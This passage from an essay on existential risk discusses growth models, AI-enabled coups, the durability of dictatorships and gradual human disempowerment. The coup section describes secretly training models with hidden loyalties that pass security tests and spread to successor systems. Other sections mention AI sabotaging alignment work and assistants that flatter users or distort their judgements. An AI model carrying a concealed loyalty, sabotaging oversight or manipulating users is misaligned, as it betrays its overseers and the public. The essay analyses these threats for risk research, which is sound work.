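Even if one developer built perfect safeguards, others could use the same ideas to build superintelligence with different safeguards, or none. Nuclear weapons need expensive plants and materials that are hard to obtain, so governments can limit their spread, but the cost of building an AI of a given ability falls quickly. Nielsen therefore thinks that every superintelligence ever built would have to be safe, which seems to require total surveillance. He would prefer a system in which people watch each other and the authorities to one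 that serves only governments or companies.

Nielsen does not regard disaster as inevitable. As a young man he worried about overpopulation and the ozone hole, and people largely solved both problems, often in ways few had foreseen. He warns pessimists against assuming a problem has no solution just because they and their friends cannot think of one. But he admits that he spent decades expecting similar progress on the danger from superintelligence, and that the problem now seems to be getting worse.

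### A lasting solution?

The natural reply is that an aligned superintelligence could protect people from the dangerous inventions it makes possible. Vaccines, filters and software repairs deal with particular threats, so defenders have to start again when a different threat appears. A superintelligence could find each new threat before anyone else and prepare a defence. Bostrom modifies his urn of inventions so that the balls' textures give some clue to their colour. An AI that could judge texture accurately would let people draw protective inventions first, and it could do the same for every later invention if it stayed ahead of its rivals.

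This is a better answer than any single defence, and it does not depend on every future invention being harmless. But MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that some dangers will arrive before aligned superintelligence, and that people will have to arrange some solutions, such as agreements to share power, beforehand. An AI able to find the recipe for a weapon might be available years before one able to protect everyone from it.

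The reply is also incomplete for weapons that have no defence. If nuclear bombs were easy to make, even a brilliant AI adviser might find no way to protect a city, and could only help to stop people from building the bombs. An aligned AI would then have to monitor workshops and homes everywhere, and prevent other people's AI from helping bomb-makers. It could offer a lasting solution by taking over the work of Bostrom's police and global authority, but that would bring back the dangers of a constitution enforced by AI. Nielsen's argument therefore shows that an AI that merely obeys its users is not enough, though it does not show that humanity is doomed.

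### Does speed raise the total risk?

Suppose that 100 dangerous inventions lie ahead, and that each has a 0.5 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe. Humanity's chance of surviving them all is 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 61 per cent, whether people make the inventions over a decade or a millennium. Making them within a decade concentrates the 39 per cent risk into ten years. Spreading them over a millennium lowers the hazard rate to about 5 per cent per century but leaves the total risk unchanged.

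As with the timing of superintelligence, waiting exposes the world to other dangers, such as existing nuclear arsenals, but haste leaves less time to prepare for each invention. The table's middle column adds a risk of 0.1 per cent a year from existing dangers and assumes that the last invention ends those dangers. The final column also assumes that each invention carries a risk of 1 per cent if people make them all in a decade, 0.5 per cent if they take a century, and 0.25 per cent if they take a millennium.

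| Time taken for all 100 inventions | Survival if only inventions are dangerous | With existing dangers as well | If haste also makes each invention riskier |
|---|---|---|---|
| A decade | 61% | 60% | 36% |
| A century | 61% | 55% | 55% |
| A millennium | 61% | 22% | 29% |

Faster progress is better if only existing dangers are counted, but an intermediate pace is best when both effects are included. The advantage of the decade over the century disappears if haste raises the risk of each invention only from 0.5 to 0.6 per cent. These figures are hypothetical, and nobody has measured how much risk haste would add.

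Trammell and Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion using an economic model. In the model, the rate of technological growth that minimises total risk is typically positive and may easily be high. According to a passage from the paper quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), bringing dangerous experiments forward leaves total risk unchanged unless the danger rises more than in proportion to the pace. In that case there may be a limit to how fast people should go, but stopping completely is never safest while existing technology carries any risk.

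### Growing out of danger

The model began with Aschenbrenner's *Existential risk and growth* (2020), which found that existential risk may first rise and then fall as an economy grows. Economists call this shape a Kuznets curve, after Simon Kuznets, who thought that inequality followed it. Poor societies accept danger in exchange for higher consumption. Richer ones gain less from consuming more and have more to lose, so they spend more on safety. In the original paper, he argued that even a short period of stagnation would substantially harm humanity's long-run chances. He also found that catastrophe becomes unavoidable if growth adds too much danger and research runs into diminishing returns too quickly.

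Thorstad objected that the danger comes from new technology, not from consumption. People could consume no more than today and still face a newly invented weapon. *Summary: High risk, low reward* notes that without the link to consumption, the model gives no strong reason to expect the danger to fall.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) answered with a different version, in which the hazard rate is

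*k* × *A*^*α* × *x*^*β*

Here *A* is the level of technology, which determines how much people could consume, and *x* is the share they actually consume. They give up the rest for safety, either by spending it on protection or by forgoing dangerous products. *k* is a constant, *α* measures how fast technology adds danger, and *β* measures how strongly consuming a smaller share reduces it. If *β* is greater than *α*, a society that keeps its consumption constant and devotes all further growth to safety becomes safer. In this version technology creates the danger directly, which answers Thorstad's objection as he stated it.

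In their model, a planner chooses *x* to give people the best lives, allowing for the chance of catastrophe and caring less about the distant future than the present. As people grow richer, extra consumption becomes less valuable. If that value falls quickly enough, the planner eventually sacrifices enough to push the hazard rate towards zero, and humanity has a chance of lasting indefinitely.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate this with economic growth of 2 per cent a year and a present catastrophe risk of 0.1 per cent a year. The risk rises for about 25 years and then falls, and the chance of never suffering a catastrophe is about 65 per cent. A sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, because people would skip ten dangerous years.

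The risk falls slowly, by about 0.4 per cent a year in the long run, and would take roughly 1,800 years to reach 0.01 per cent per century, the level in Thorstad's most hopeful case. If technology grew ten times as fast from now on, people would spend a tenth as long at each dangerous level of technology, and the chance of survival would rise to at least 96 per cent. That is a strong case for faster growth, provided that safety policy keeps up.

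### When safety does not keep up

Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which policy does not keep up. Suppose that safety measures improve on a fixed schedule, cutting the danger from technology by a factor of (1 + *t*)² by year *t*, and that this danger would otherwise grow as (1 + *t*)^*n*. If *n* is 0.5, the total risk stays finite and humanity has about a 14 per cent chance of surviving for ever. If faster progress raises *n* to 1.5, the chance falls to zero. This resembles the decade that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe, in which AI speeds up research but parliaments meet only as often as before.

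Present policy does not look much like the planner's. Ord estimated that in 2020 the world spent about $100 million specifically on reducing existential risk, roughly a millionth of its output. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this figure greatly understates the relevant effort because it leaves out safety regulations and spending that also prevents smaller disasters. But they accept that bad policy could weaken or reverse their result.

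Rival states may not become more careful as they grow richer. A commenter in the online discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* argued that the fear of falling behind or being conquered can drive governments to spend on war and dangerous technology no matter how much their people consume. A planner who governs the whole world has no such fear. The result therefore depends heavily on cooperation between states, which Bostrom thinks is missing.

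The condition that *β* is greater than *α* also excludes the worst black balls, because it guarantees that people can always buy more safety without consuming less than before. If anyone could make a nuclear bomb in a kitchen, surveillance might be the only protection people could buy. The model shows why a rich and well-governed world would probably want to be safe, but it assumes that such a world will be able to buy safety.

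### Technological maturity

The series of inventions might come to an end. At technological maturity, people would have discovered nearly every useful technology, so no black ball could surprise them. If reaching maturity would take another 1,000 years at today's pace, AI that made progress ten times as fast would shorten the wait to a century. These figures are only illustrative, because nobody knows how much remains to be discovered.

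Technological maturity would help defenders, who would face a known list of threats and could spend centuries preparing for each. They might eventually find every repairable weakness, as programmers might in software that never changes. But some weaknesses might be impossible to repair, and Bostrom acknowledges that destruction could still have the advantage over defense at maturity, in which case waiting would not help.

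The end of invention therefore removes the transition risk and leaves the state risk. Suppose a mature civilization lives with 100 dangerous technologies, each with a 0.01 per cent chance of ending it in any century. The total risk is about 1 per cent per century, which gives the civilization less than an even chance of lasting 7,000 years. To reduce the total to 0.01 per cent per century, the average risk from each technology would have to be one in a million.

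Maturity might not be permanent either. A war could destroy the factories and institutions that kept dangerous technologies in check but leave the instructions for making the weapons in books and computer files. In Bostrom's story of the easy bomb, survivors can use that knowledge once they rebuild their industry, and if they have forgotten it, physicists discover it again. Survivors who also kept records of the defences might do better the second time.

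If the mature world had even one weapon that was easy to make and impossible to defend against, people would have to prevent its use for as long as civilization lasted. That would take nearly perfect surveillance, and whoever ran it would hold more power over ordinary life than any government has ever had.

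## Seizure of power by a small group with AI

A government that could watch every workshop and home would hold enormous power, and AI might let a few people seize such power without anyone else's consent. Until now, people planning a coup have needed accomplices. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI better than the best human experts at weapons design, hacking and strategy would remove that need. A handful of people, or just one, could then seize control of a state, even an established democracy.

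### How AI could help the plotters

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three dynamics, one of which is AI that is openly loyal to an individual leader. A president or general could replace soldiers and officials with systems that obey nobody else, and would no longer have to persuade anyone.

The head of an AI company could give a model a hidden loyalty by secretly training it to serve him. Military robots running that model would pass the army's security tests and later turn on the government. Because developers use AI to help build the next model, the loyalty could spread to systems whose makers knew nothing about it.

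A few officials or executives could also seize power by keeping the strongest AI system to themselves and using it to design weapons or break into computers until nobody could resist them. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of how companies use their own unreleased models, gives a hypothetical example in which an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted use of their company's next system and, with nobody supervising them, gradually turn it to their own ends.

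### Soldiers who refused

In April 1961, four retired French generals seized Algiers to stop Algeria from becoming independent. President Charles de Gaulle appealed to the troops by radio, most conscripts refused to follow the generals, and the revolt collapsed within days. During the Soviet coup attempt of August 1991, an elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament. When President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in South Korea in December 2024, many of the soldiers he sent to the National Assembly held back, and lawmakers voted within hours to end martial law.

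AI soldiers that obeyed every order would do so without hesitation. Until now, rulers have needed other people's help to use force, and this has limited their power without having to be written into a constitution. A leader who replaced those people with AI soldiers would remove that limit.

Coups have been very rare in rich democracies, but *The easiest pathway to control is through executive power* argues against relying on that record. Chile was a stable democracy until its 1973 coup. Countries in the same period also share technology and ideas, so their records are not independent evidence. Elections, court cases and new laws take months or years, and AI could change too quickly for them to respond in time.

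### Safeguards

Davidson and his co-authors want developers to forbid their AI to help with coups, enforce the ban, and audit models for secret loyalties. They also want several independent parties to have access to the strongest systems. They ask governments to set principles for their own use of AI, oversee leading AI projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

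Buying military robots from several suppliers could greatly reduce this risk. Suppose a plotter has a 5 per cent chance of planting a hidden loyalty in any one supplier's systems. An army with one supplier faces a 5 per cent risk. If five suppliers each provide a fifth of the robots and the plotter needs to compromise three of them, the risk falls to about 0.1 per cent. But it would return to nearly 5 per cent if all five built their robots on the same model, because a hidden loyalty in that model could spread to all of them.

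Audits are less certain to work. The test by Marks and colleagues suggests that auditors need a model's weights and training data, so they would depend on cooperation from the company they suspect.

Sharing the strongest systems is also risky, because a model that helps a parliament oversee a president might help someone else make a dangerous pathogen. Most of the safeguards depend on executives and heads of government accepting limits on themselves. They are most likely to agree early, before any of them knows who will be in a position to seize power.

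### How concentrated AI is

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that leading companies' advantages in data and computing power reinforce themselves, and that the resulting concentration of power will be nearly impossible to reverse. It quotes OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever as saying that AI could create "infinitely stable dictatorships".

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that a small lead can become decisive if growth keeps accelerating. Suppose capability doubles whenever the time left before some future date halves, and one country runs six months behind another on the same curve. The leader is 10 per cent ahead five years before the date, 50 per cent ahead one year before it, and seven times as capable as the follower one month before it. Real growth would slow before the date, and the follower could then catch up, but the leader might already have used its advantage.

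The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Anthropic and OpenAI have both kept some of their strongest systems from the public, but rivals can catch up quickly. GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview's first hacking results after about a month. A few companies hold most of the capability, but so far none has kept a long lead over the others. For a coup, a company's lead over its rivals may matter less than the gap between its internal models and the ones that courts, parliaments and armies can use, and outsiders can see little of that gap.

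*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that winning the race to superintelligence could end a country's democracy, because whichever company, project leader or part of the security services controlled the system would have a decisive advantage over everyone else in the country.

### The case that one ruler would end the perils

If the plotters took over the whole world instead of one country, their ruler would have no rivals left to race against or fight. He could test each new generation of AI for as long as he liked and stop reckless inventors everywhere. He would also supply both of Bostrom's general protections, total surveillance and a global authority. Bostrom says the case for these protections grows stronger the more likely it is that the world is vulnerable, in a passage quoted by a commenter on the online essay *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*.

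If extinction is the only concern, this argument may well be right. Most of Ord's total risk estimate comes from dangers that people would have to create, and a ruler who wanted to live would have strong reason to prevent them.

The argument fails if the plotters take only one country. Rivals would still exist, and the new regime might be more warlike than the old one. Egorov and Sonin (2026) note in *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* that dictatorships started nearly all the wars since 1945, with the American invasion of Iraq as a prominent exception. Other governments might also attack the new regime before its AI grew stronger.

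### The case that one ruler would prolong them

A coup that relied on AI might hand power to the AI itself. A reader who commented on *AI-Enabled Coups* pointed out that plotters would have to trust their systems to seize power and could not easily have people control those systems at the same time. If the AI were misaligned, the coup would put it in command of an army.

If the AI stayed obedient, everyone's safety would depend on one person's judgement. In 1957 Mao told communist leaders in Moscow that if a nuclear war killed half of humanity, the other half would remain and the world would become socialist. Other people could restrain Mao, but nobody could restrain a ruler with an AI army. In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill argues that people who become dictators are more likely than others to be sadistic, narcissistic or psychopathic, and that a dictator never has to hear an opposing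 view.

Dictators also tend to lose touch with the facts. In 1958 Chinese officials afraid to disappoint Mao reported a grain harvest almost twice the real one, and the state went on taking grain from starving villages. Egorov and Sonin offer an explanation of why rational dictators end up so badly informed. In their model, a ruler does not know whether his regime is vulnerable. He can choose a safe policy, which has drawbacks, or a risky one, which brings him down only if the regime is vulnerable. A competent adviser can tell him whether it is, but can also tell when the opposition is likely to win, and may falsely reassure him in the hope of a job in the next government.

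A ruler who has repressed his opponents can expect the same treatment if he loses power. He therefore prefers loyal advisers who know too little to betray him, which makes his decisions worse. Egorov and Sonin's examples of disastrous decisions include Hitler's attack on the Soviet Union and Saddam Hussein's invasion of Kuwait.

AI could break this pattern, because an AI adviser might be both competent and loyal, with no career to protect under the next government. History therefore gives less reason to expect an AI-backed ruler to blunder. But a ruler who knew that an AI could be secretly loyal to someone else might fear a brilliant AI as much as a brilliant minister, and choose a weaker one. He might also train it to agree with him.

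If the ruler were mortal, somebody would eventually inherit his controls. Suppose each ruler reigned for 30 years and one in 20 was reckless enough to cause an existential catastrophe. The world would then have only about an even chance of surviving 13 rulers, or roughly 400 years.

If a small group seized power with AI, others would want to take that power from them. Joseph Saleh, an engineer who studied the reigns of 69 Roman emperors, found that 62 per cent of them died violently. An AI army could make a regime harder to overthrow, but a successful plotter would gain more. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that a cyberattack on an automated army can transfer the army to the attacker, whereas a bomb would only destroy it. The regime would have to keep its software secure for as long as it lasted, because a plotter would need to break in only once.

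### How dictators fall

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the fair point that concentrated power is not in itself a catastrophe. Anyone who predicts permanent tyranny has to explain why the usual ways of correcting it, seen in past dictatorships, would fail. The political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008.

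| How the ruler lost power | Number of rulers | What loyal AI might change |
|---|---|---|
| Coup by insiders | 205 | The ruler would need no officers or ministers who could carry one out |
| Popular uprising | 32 | AI soldiers and police would not change sides |
| Public pressure for democracy | 30 | The ruler could ignore strikes and protests |
| Assassination | 20 | Protection would improve, but an attacker might still succeed |
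| Foreign intervention | 16 | Little, as long as strong rival states existed |

The top three causes account for 88 per cent of these cases. Suppose a ruler has a 5 per cent chance each year of losing power in one of the five ways, so that he lasts 20 years on average. If AI removed the top three causes and changed nothing else, the yearly chance would fall to 0.6 per cent, and a ruler who did not age would last about 170 years on average. If he also conquered every rival, leaving assassination as the only threat, he would last about 300 years on average.

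Those are very long reigns, but a time of perils ends only if safety lasts for many thousands of years. A regime would have to reduce the remaining dangers much further, for example with the methods that could preserve an AI-enforced constitution. The figures are also for rulers, and a regime can outlive its ruler. Barbara Geddes, another political scientist, found that among postwar dictatorships that had ended by the late 1990s, those built around one person lasted about 15 years on average and single-party regimes about 23. A party can replace a dead leader more easily than a personal following can, and an AI administration might do it even more easily.

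### Caplan on lasting totalitarianism

Caplan developed his argument about succession in "The Totalitarian Threat", his chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). Totalitarian rule, which tries to control nearly every part of people's lives, has usually ended sooner than ordinary dictatorship. Caplan argues that it ended because later leaders no longer wanted to sacrifice lives and wealth to maintain it, not because it worked badly. Stalin and Mao were most secure while millions starved, and reform came when conditions were better.

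Those leaders lost faith partly because they could see richer and freer countries. A regime could cut off contact with foreigners, but it would then fall behind and become easy to conquer. Caplan concludes that totalitarianism would be much more stable in a world with no free countries, whether one government ruled it or a few tyrannies shared it, as in George Orwell's novel *1984*. A tyranny that ruled the whole world could stagnate safely because it would have no rivals to overtake it.

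In "The Totalitarian Threat" (2008), Bryan Caplan thinks better surveillance alone would do little to prolong a totalitarian regime, because the main danger to such regimes came from secret doubters within the party rather than frightened citizens. He expected that brain scans, genetic screening or longer lives for leaders might remove that danger. Loyal AI officials would remove it more thoroughly, since a ruler who had them would not need a party.

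Caplan estimates a 5 per cent chance of a lasting world tyranny within the next thousand years, but lowers this to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries does not fall and raises it to 25 per cent if only one country is left. He therefore warns that a world government set up to prevent other catastrophes might be more dangerous than those catastrophes. 80,000 Hours shares some of this concern but doubts that such a regime could overcome the technical obstacles and the resistance of its citizens and other countries.

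Whether Caplan's warning is right depends on how dangerous a divided world is. If the risk were 1.2 per cent per century, it would total about 11 per cent over a thousand years, well below the 25 per cent chance he gives of a world government becoming a lasting tyranny. If it were 9 per cent per century, roughly Ord's total without AI, it would reach about 61 per cent, and a world government that removed the danger would be the safer choice. But Caplan assumes that any world government would begin democratically. One that began with an AI-enabled coup would already be a dictatorship, so its chance of becoming a lasting tyranny would presumably be well above 25 per cent.

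He also doubted that a nation could dominate the world through a breakthrough in AI, because modern communications would spread the breakthrough to others too soon. The short leads of 2026 support his view so far. But he wrote before anyone had reason to think that AI might soon speed up its own development, and that possibility is the main reason to expect leads to grow.

### Safe from extinction, lost for good

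A stable tyranny might stop every war and every dangerous experiment, and people might survive under it for a million years. Under Bostrom's and Ord's definitions, this would still be an existential catastrophe if nobody could ever remove the regime and it prevented humanity from achieving most of its potential. Caplan suggests that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction.

Suppose that without a seizure of power, humanity would have a 20 per cent chance of extinction over the next thousand years and no chance of permanent tyranny. Suppose also that a single ruler would cut the extinction risk to 1 per cent, but that there were an even chance of his rule becoming a permanent tyranny. His rule would be better judged by extinction risk alone, but the total risk of existential catastrophe, which includes permanent tyranny, would rise to about 50 per cent. On these numbers,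 his rule would make humanity's future safer only if the chance of permanent tyranny were below about 19 per cent.

A tyranny that eventually fell would not be an existential catastrophe if humanity recovered, but it might not end the perils either, since rival states and their weapons could return. For a seizure of power to end the perils well, the ruler would have to make the world safe and then share or give up power without undoing that safety. MacAskill allows that a dictator might choose to step down. The Roman general Sulla marched on Rome and ruled as dictator, then stepped down and left the republic's institutions in place. About thirty years later, Julius Caesar also marched on Rome, and the republic did not recover.

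## Gradual loss of human control

People could lose control of their future gradually, without a coup, a hostile AI or any single decisive event. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that governments, markets and cultures serve people fairly well largely because they need people to function. If AI did the work instead, the pressure to serve people would weaken, and it would not return as long as AI remained better or cheaper than human workers. This is one of the strongest arguments that AI could prolong the time of perils indefinitely.

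### Why institutions serve people

People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. They also influence institutions just by being needed. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind of influence may matter more, and that people underrate it because they have never seen a society without it.

In the United States, pay for work has made up about 60 per cent of national output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. Companies produce what people want because people have money, and most people have money because companies need their labour. Earlier machines took over single tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved to other tasks. AI that could do nearly all mental work might also take over the tasks that workers would move to.

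Governments need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Governments funded by oil instead of taxes can more easily ignore their citizens. Norway is a partial exception, since it was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. But Norway still relies on its people to staff its ministries and army, and a government run by AI would not.

Culture also depends on people. An ideology that ruins its followers has usually died out with them, which has limited the harm it could do. That limit would disappear if AI systems could sustain an ideology without human believers.

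Competition drives companies and governments to replace human decision-makers with AI. A company that insists on human approval for every decision may lose to one that lets AI decide, and governments face similar pressure from rival states. Young people also have less reason to train for work that AI may soon do, so employers find fewer skilled people and turn to AI sooner. Humans can lose control in this way even if no AI system seeks power and each does what its owner asked.

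### How one loss leads to others

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a direct path to disaster in which AI displaces workers until they cannot afford to live. Much of the protection against this would have to come after companies had adopted AI, by making sure people's needs were met. The obvious way to do this is to tax AI companies and pay everyone an income.

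Kulveit and colleagues answer that this shifts the burden onto the state. People would depend on the government for their living, but it would no longer need their taxes. David Duvenaud, a co-author, told 80,000 Hours that people living on such an income might feel forced to become full-time activists, because the only way to get ahead would be to persuade the government to pay their group more. He also imagines the public coming to see support for humans as wasteful, because the same resources could run millions of more sympathetic virtual beings.

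Companies might use their growing wealth to shape laws and public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades, and the new laws would make them richer. If voters asked the state to protect their culture from AI, the state would gain power over what voters believe.

In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people stay comfortable but lose influence. In the worse one, they can no longer afford land, energy or food. Prosperity could hide the milder loss. Suppose people own the whole economy at first, and their wealth grows by 5 per cent a year while the economy grows by 10 per cent. After 50 years they would be 11 times as rich but would own only about a tenth of the economy.

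### Disruptions that add up

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes decisive from accumulative risk. A decisive risk is the possibility of an abrupt, large event, such as a superintelligence turning on humanity, that causes extinction or permanent decline. An accumulative risk builds up through smaller disruptions that weaken society's ability to recover, until a trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

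Her main example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 per cent of people own more than 70 per cent of the world's wealth. Fake videos have made public debate almost impossible, governments watch their citizens constantly, and the world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and governments struggling with crises at home fail to cooperate. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

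A simultaneous attack on three continents is an extreme shock, so the example gives little idea of how small a trigger might be enough. Kasirzadeh also considers the objection that past civilizations have collapsed without humanity dying out or failing to recover. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. This explains how a collapse could become global, but it doesn't show that the collapse would be permanent. The world economy recovered from the pandemic within a few years.

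### A hazard that keeps rising

A sudden AI catastrophe would be a spike in the hazard rate, and humanity would be safer after surviving it. An accumulating danger could instead make other shocks more likely to destroy civilization. Suppose that a severe shock, such as a pandemic or a financial crash, strikes once a decade whatever people do. If one shock in 10,000 destroys civilization, the risk is about 0.1 per cent per century. If AI has weakened society so that one in 100 does, the risk rises to nearly 10 per cent. Someone who sorts risks by immediate cause, as Ord does, might attribute the collapse to a pandemic and miss AI's part in it.

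The table compares two dangers that both carry a 10 per cent risk in the first century. The risk from one then falls to 0.01 per cent per century. The annual risk from the other starts at zero and rises steadily, so the chance of surviving it for *n* centuries is 0.9^(*n*²).

| Century | Risk if the danger comes once | Chance of surviving to the century's end | Risk if the danger keeps rising | Chance of surviving to the century's end |
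|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 10% | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| 2nd | 0.01% | 90% | 27% | 66% |
| 3rd | 0.01% | 90% | 41% | 39% |
| 4th | 0.01% | 90% | 52% | 19% |
| 5th | 0.01% | 90% | 61% | 7% |

People would have to survive for a long time before they could tell whether the danger comes once or keeps rising. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely would still put the probability of rising danger at 42 per cent after two centuries without a catastrophe. By Thorstad's method, cutting the first century's risk by a tenth gains 100*v* if the danger comes once, but only about 0.025*v* if it keeps rising. Halving the speed of the rise would lengthen humanity's expected future only from 2.2 to 3.4 centuries.

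The steady rise in danger is an assumption, just as *The Economics of p(doom)* assumes a hazard that grows with consumption. The danger might level off once machines had replaced people nearly everywhere, if institutions had by then settled into a form that still served people. But only deliberate measures could keep those institutions serving people, because they would no longer depend on them.

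It would also be hard to say when a catastrophe had happened. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, disempowerment is permanent only when people have lost their influence and have no realistic means of restoring it. How much influence people have today is therefore a separate question from how likely they are to lose it for good. People could lose much of their influence and later regain it, or they could still be voting in regular elections long after the loss had become irreversible.

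### Whether owners and voters would stay in charge

Tom Davidson sets out the main objections in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. Workers might lose their wages, but profits would go to the machines' owners, who by default would be people. Aligned AI could invest on their behalf. If AI systems earned wages, competition from cheap copies might push those wages down to running costs, and governments could tax anything above that.

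Davidson therefore expects wealth and power to end up with a few people. He finds it hard to see how the dozens of people who control the leading countries and AI companies would lose power as well, since truthful AI advisers could warn them and help them cooperate. He guesses that everyone losing power despite successful alignment is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

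A tenth of Ord's 1 in 10 estimate of the risk from AI would still be 1 per cent, a hundred times the risk per century in Thorstad's most hopeful case. Davidson's guess is very rough, and he doesn't say the danger would return every century. If it did, it alone would rule out the very long future that Shulman expects.

Ownership doesn't always bring control. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite starting from a strong position. British officials still collect taxes in the King's name, but he has no say in how the government spends them. However, English kings lost much of their power openly, through a civil war and a revolution, so their history is a poor guide to a loss of control that nobody notices.

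People might each use a loyal AI agent to defend their interests. Kulveit (2025), in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, thinks this would help a little, but points out that companies and governments would have agents too. Someone who sues a large company today can sometimes outwit it because both sides rely on human brains. In future, the company could buy far more computing power than the person suing it. Its agents could also work together, while those of millions of people would pursue different aims. Kulveit concludes that people would need a state that protects their influence, but he and his colleagues expect the state to become less responsive to them at the same time.

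Davidson doubts that AI could stay slightly misaligned for long, because developers would set millions of AI systems to work on alignment. If those systems were good enough to help, each generation would be better aligned than the last. If they sabotaged the work, humanity would face the familiar danger of AI that seeks power. This is a strong objection to scenarios that depend on mildly misaligned AI, but it is weaker against Kulveit's main concern, that an economy could drift away from human interests even if every AI system in it followed its instructions.

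He also argues that handing decisions to aligned AI could be good for people, who are often selfish and incompetent. The philosopher Bales's *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* likewise leaves open whether some kinds of disempowerment might be desirable. A patient who lets a surgeon decide loses nothing important if she can change surgeons. Whether the handover is safe therefore depends less on how many decisions AI makes than on whether people could regain the power to make them.

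### What competition would reward

Competition might favour institutions that treat people well. Davidson expects that people who let AI products exploit their weaknesses will visibly do badly, and that others will copy those who flourish. Human customers would also keep paying for AI that was good for them.

Kulveit and colleagues agree that competition between societies used to weed out the most harmful customs, because a society with sick, ignorant or rebellious members was weak. Once machines run the factories and the army, a society that neglects its people may be just as strong. If some countries gave up part of the benefit of AI to keep people in charge, the most powerful economies might be those where people had the least influence. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect taxes on AI and rules requiring human oversight to serve mostly as stopgaps, and admit that nobody has a concrete,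 plausible plan for stopping this loss of control.

After raising his objections, Davidson builds the most convincing version of the scenario he can. About 20 leading AI companies compete, spread over several rival blocs, while hundreds of smaller firms adapt their models. Customers prefer AI that flatters them and plays down distant dangers. Many come to believe that AI systems deserve resources for their own purposes, partly because the belief justifies what they are already doing. People who object use AI less, start fewer companies and own a shrinking share of the economy. Davidson found this more persuasive than he had expected. The scenario requires self-deception on a huge scale, but it doesn't require a villain or an obviously disastrous choice by anyone.

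### Whether people would notice and resist

Gradual loss of control gives people time to respond. Davidson thinks researchers will understand the problem much better once it begins, and that AI could then help to solve it. But it may be too late to stop an AI takeover or a coup once the danger is obvious. He sees this as a reason to work on those risks first.

Petr Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) argues that both Kulveit and Kasirzadeh model mutually reinforcing changes but leave out people who resist them. The Luddites broke textile machinery in England in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Today's opponents of AI include hunger strikers, people who try to spoil its training data, and the American screenwriters whose 2023 strike demanded limits on its use. Jedlička expects conflict between people whose living depends on AI and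 people it has displaced. He thinks the fear of advanced AI could disrupt society before the technology arrives.

Resistance makes a smooth slide into powerlessness less likely, but it does not always succeed. The machine-breakers had little lasting effect. The screenwriters won limits on AI by refusing to work, but Kulveit and colleagues expect that kind of pressure to disappear. Future protesters would have to succeed while their labour was still valuable.

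Jedlička also expects countries to diverge. The European Union has strong protections for workers, and the Chinese government can restrict AI when it chooses. A global loss of control would require all these systems to fail. A country that kept its people in charge could serve as an example to others, as free countries once did for reformers in the Soviet Union and China, but it would have to stay strong enough to survive competition with other countries.

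*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how people's ability to respond could decay. Public outrage over selected issues makes human debate look inefficient, so officials delegate more decisions to AI. People then lose the skills they would need to challenge those decisions, though they keep the right to vote. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that small losses of control in the armed forces might go undetected until people had already given up their authority. Both are arguments about what could happen, not reports on institutions where it has.

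### What would count as evidence

If this process has begun, labour's share of income should eventually fall. The official measure for American businesses, which differs from the one Kulveit and colleagues use, fell from above 60 per cent around 2000 to about 54 per cent in late 2025, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Most of the fall came before 2015, so generative AI cannot have caused that part. A continued fall would be a warning sign, but economists would have to separate the effect of AI from whatever was already driving the decline.

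Several years of rising wages would be weak evidence of safety. In a simplified model from a paper by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise while AI automates the first tasks, because people become more productive at the rest, then collapse shortly before AI can do everything. The paper suggests also measuring AI's share of output separately from that of labour and capital, the money AI systems spend without supervision, the proportion of popular culture that people create, and the complexity of new laws. Legal complexity is a poor indicator by itself, because laws were becoming longer and more complicated well before AI could draft them.

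*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for signs that it might leave users with a distorted view of reality, judgements that were not really theirs, or actions at odds with their own values. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but they became more common over time. Users also tended to rate such conversations more highly, so commercial pressure may not correct the problem. The study does not count reliance on AI by itself as disempowerment, and a person who takes bad advice still lives under institutions that depend on people.

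*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) formally defines the harm to one person as what they could have achieved without the AI adviser minus what they can expect to achieve with it, with both judged by the goals they had at the start. Otherwise, an adviser could score well by changing what the person wanted. In the model, people can also lose power while their goals stay the same, because the adviser's growing influence leaves them less able to secure anything by their own choices. The measure would be difficult to apply to a whole society, since there is no second society without AI to compare it with.

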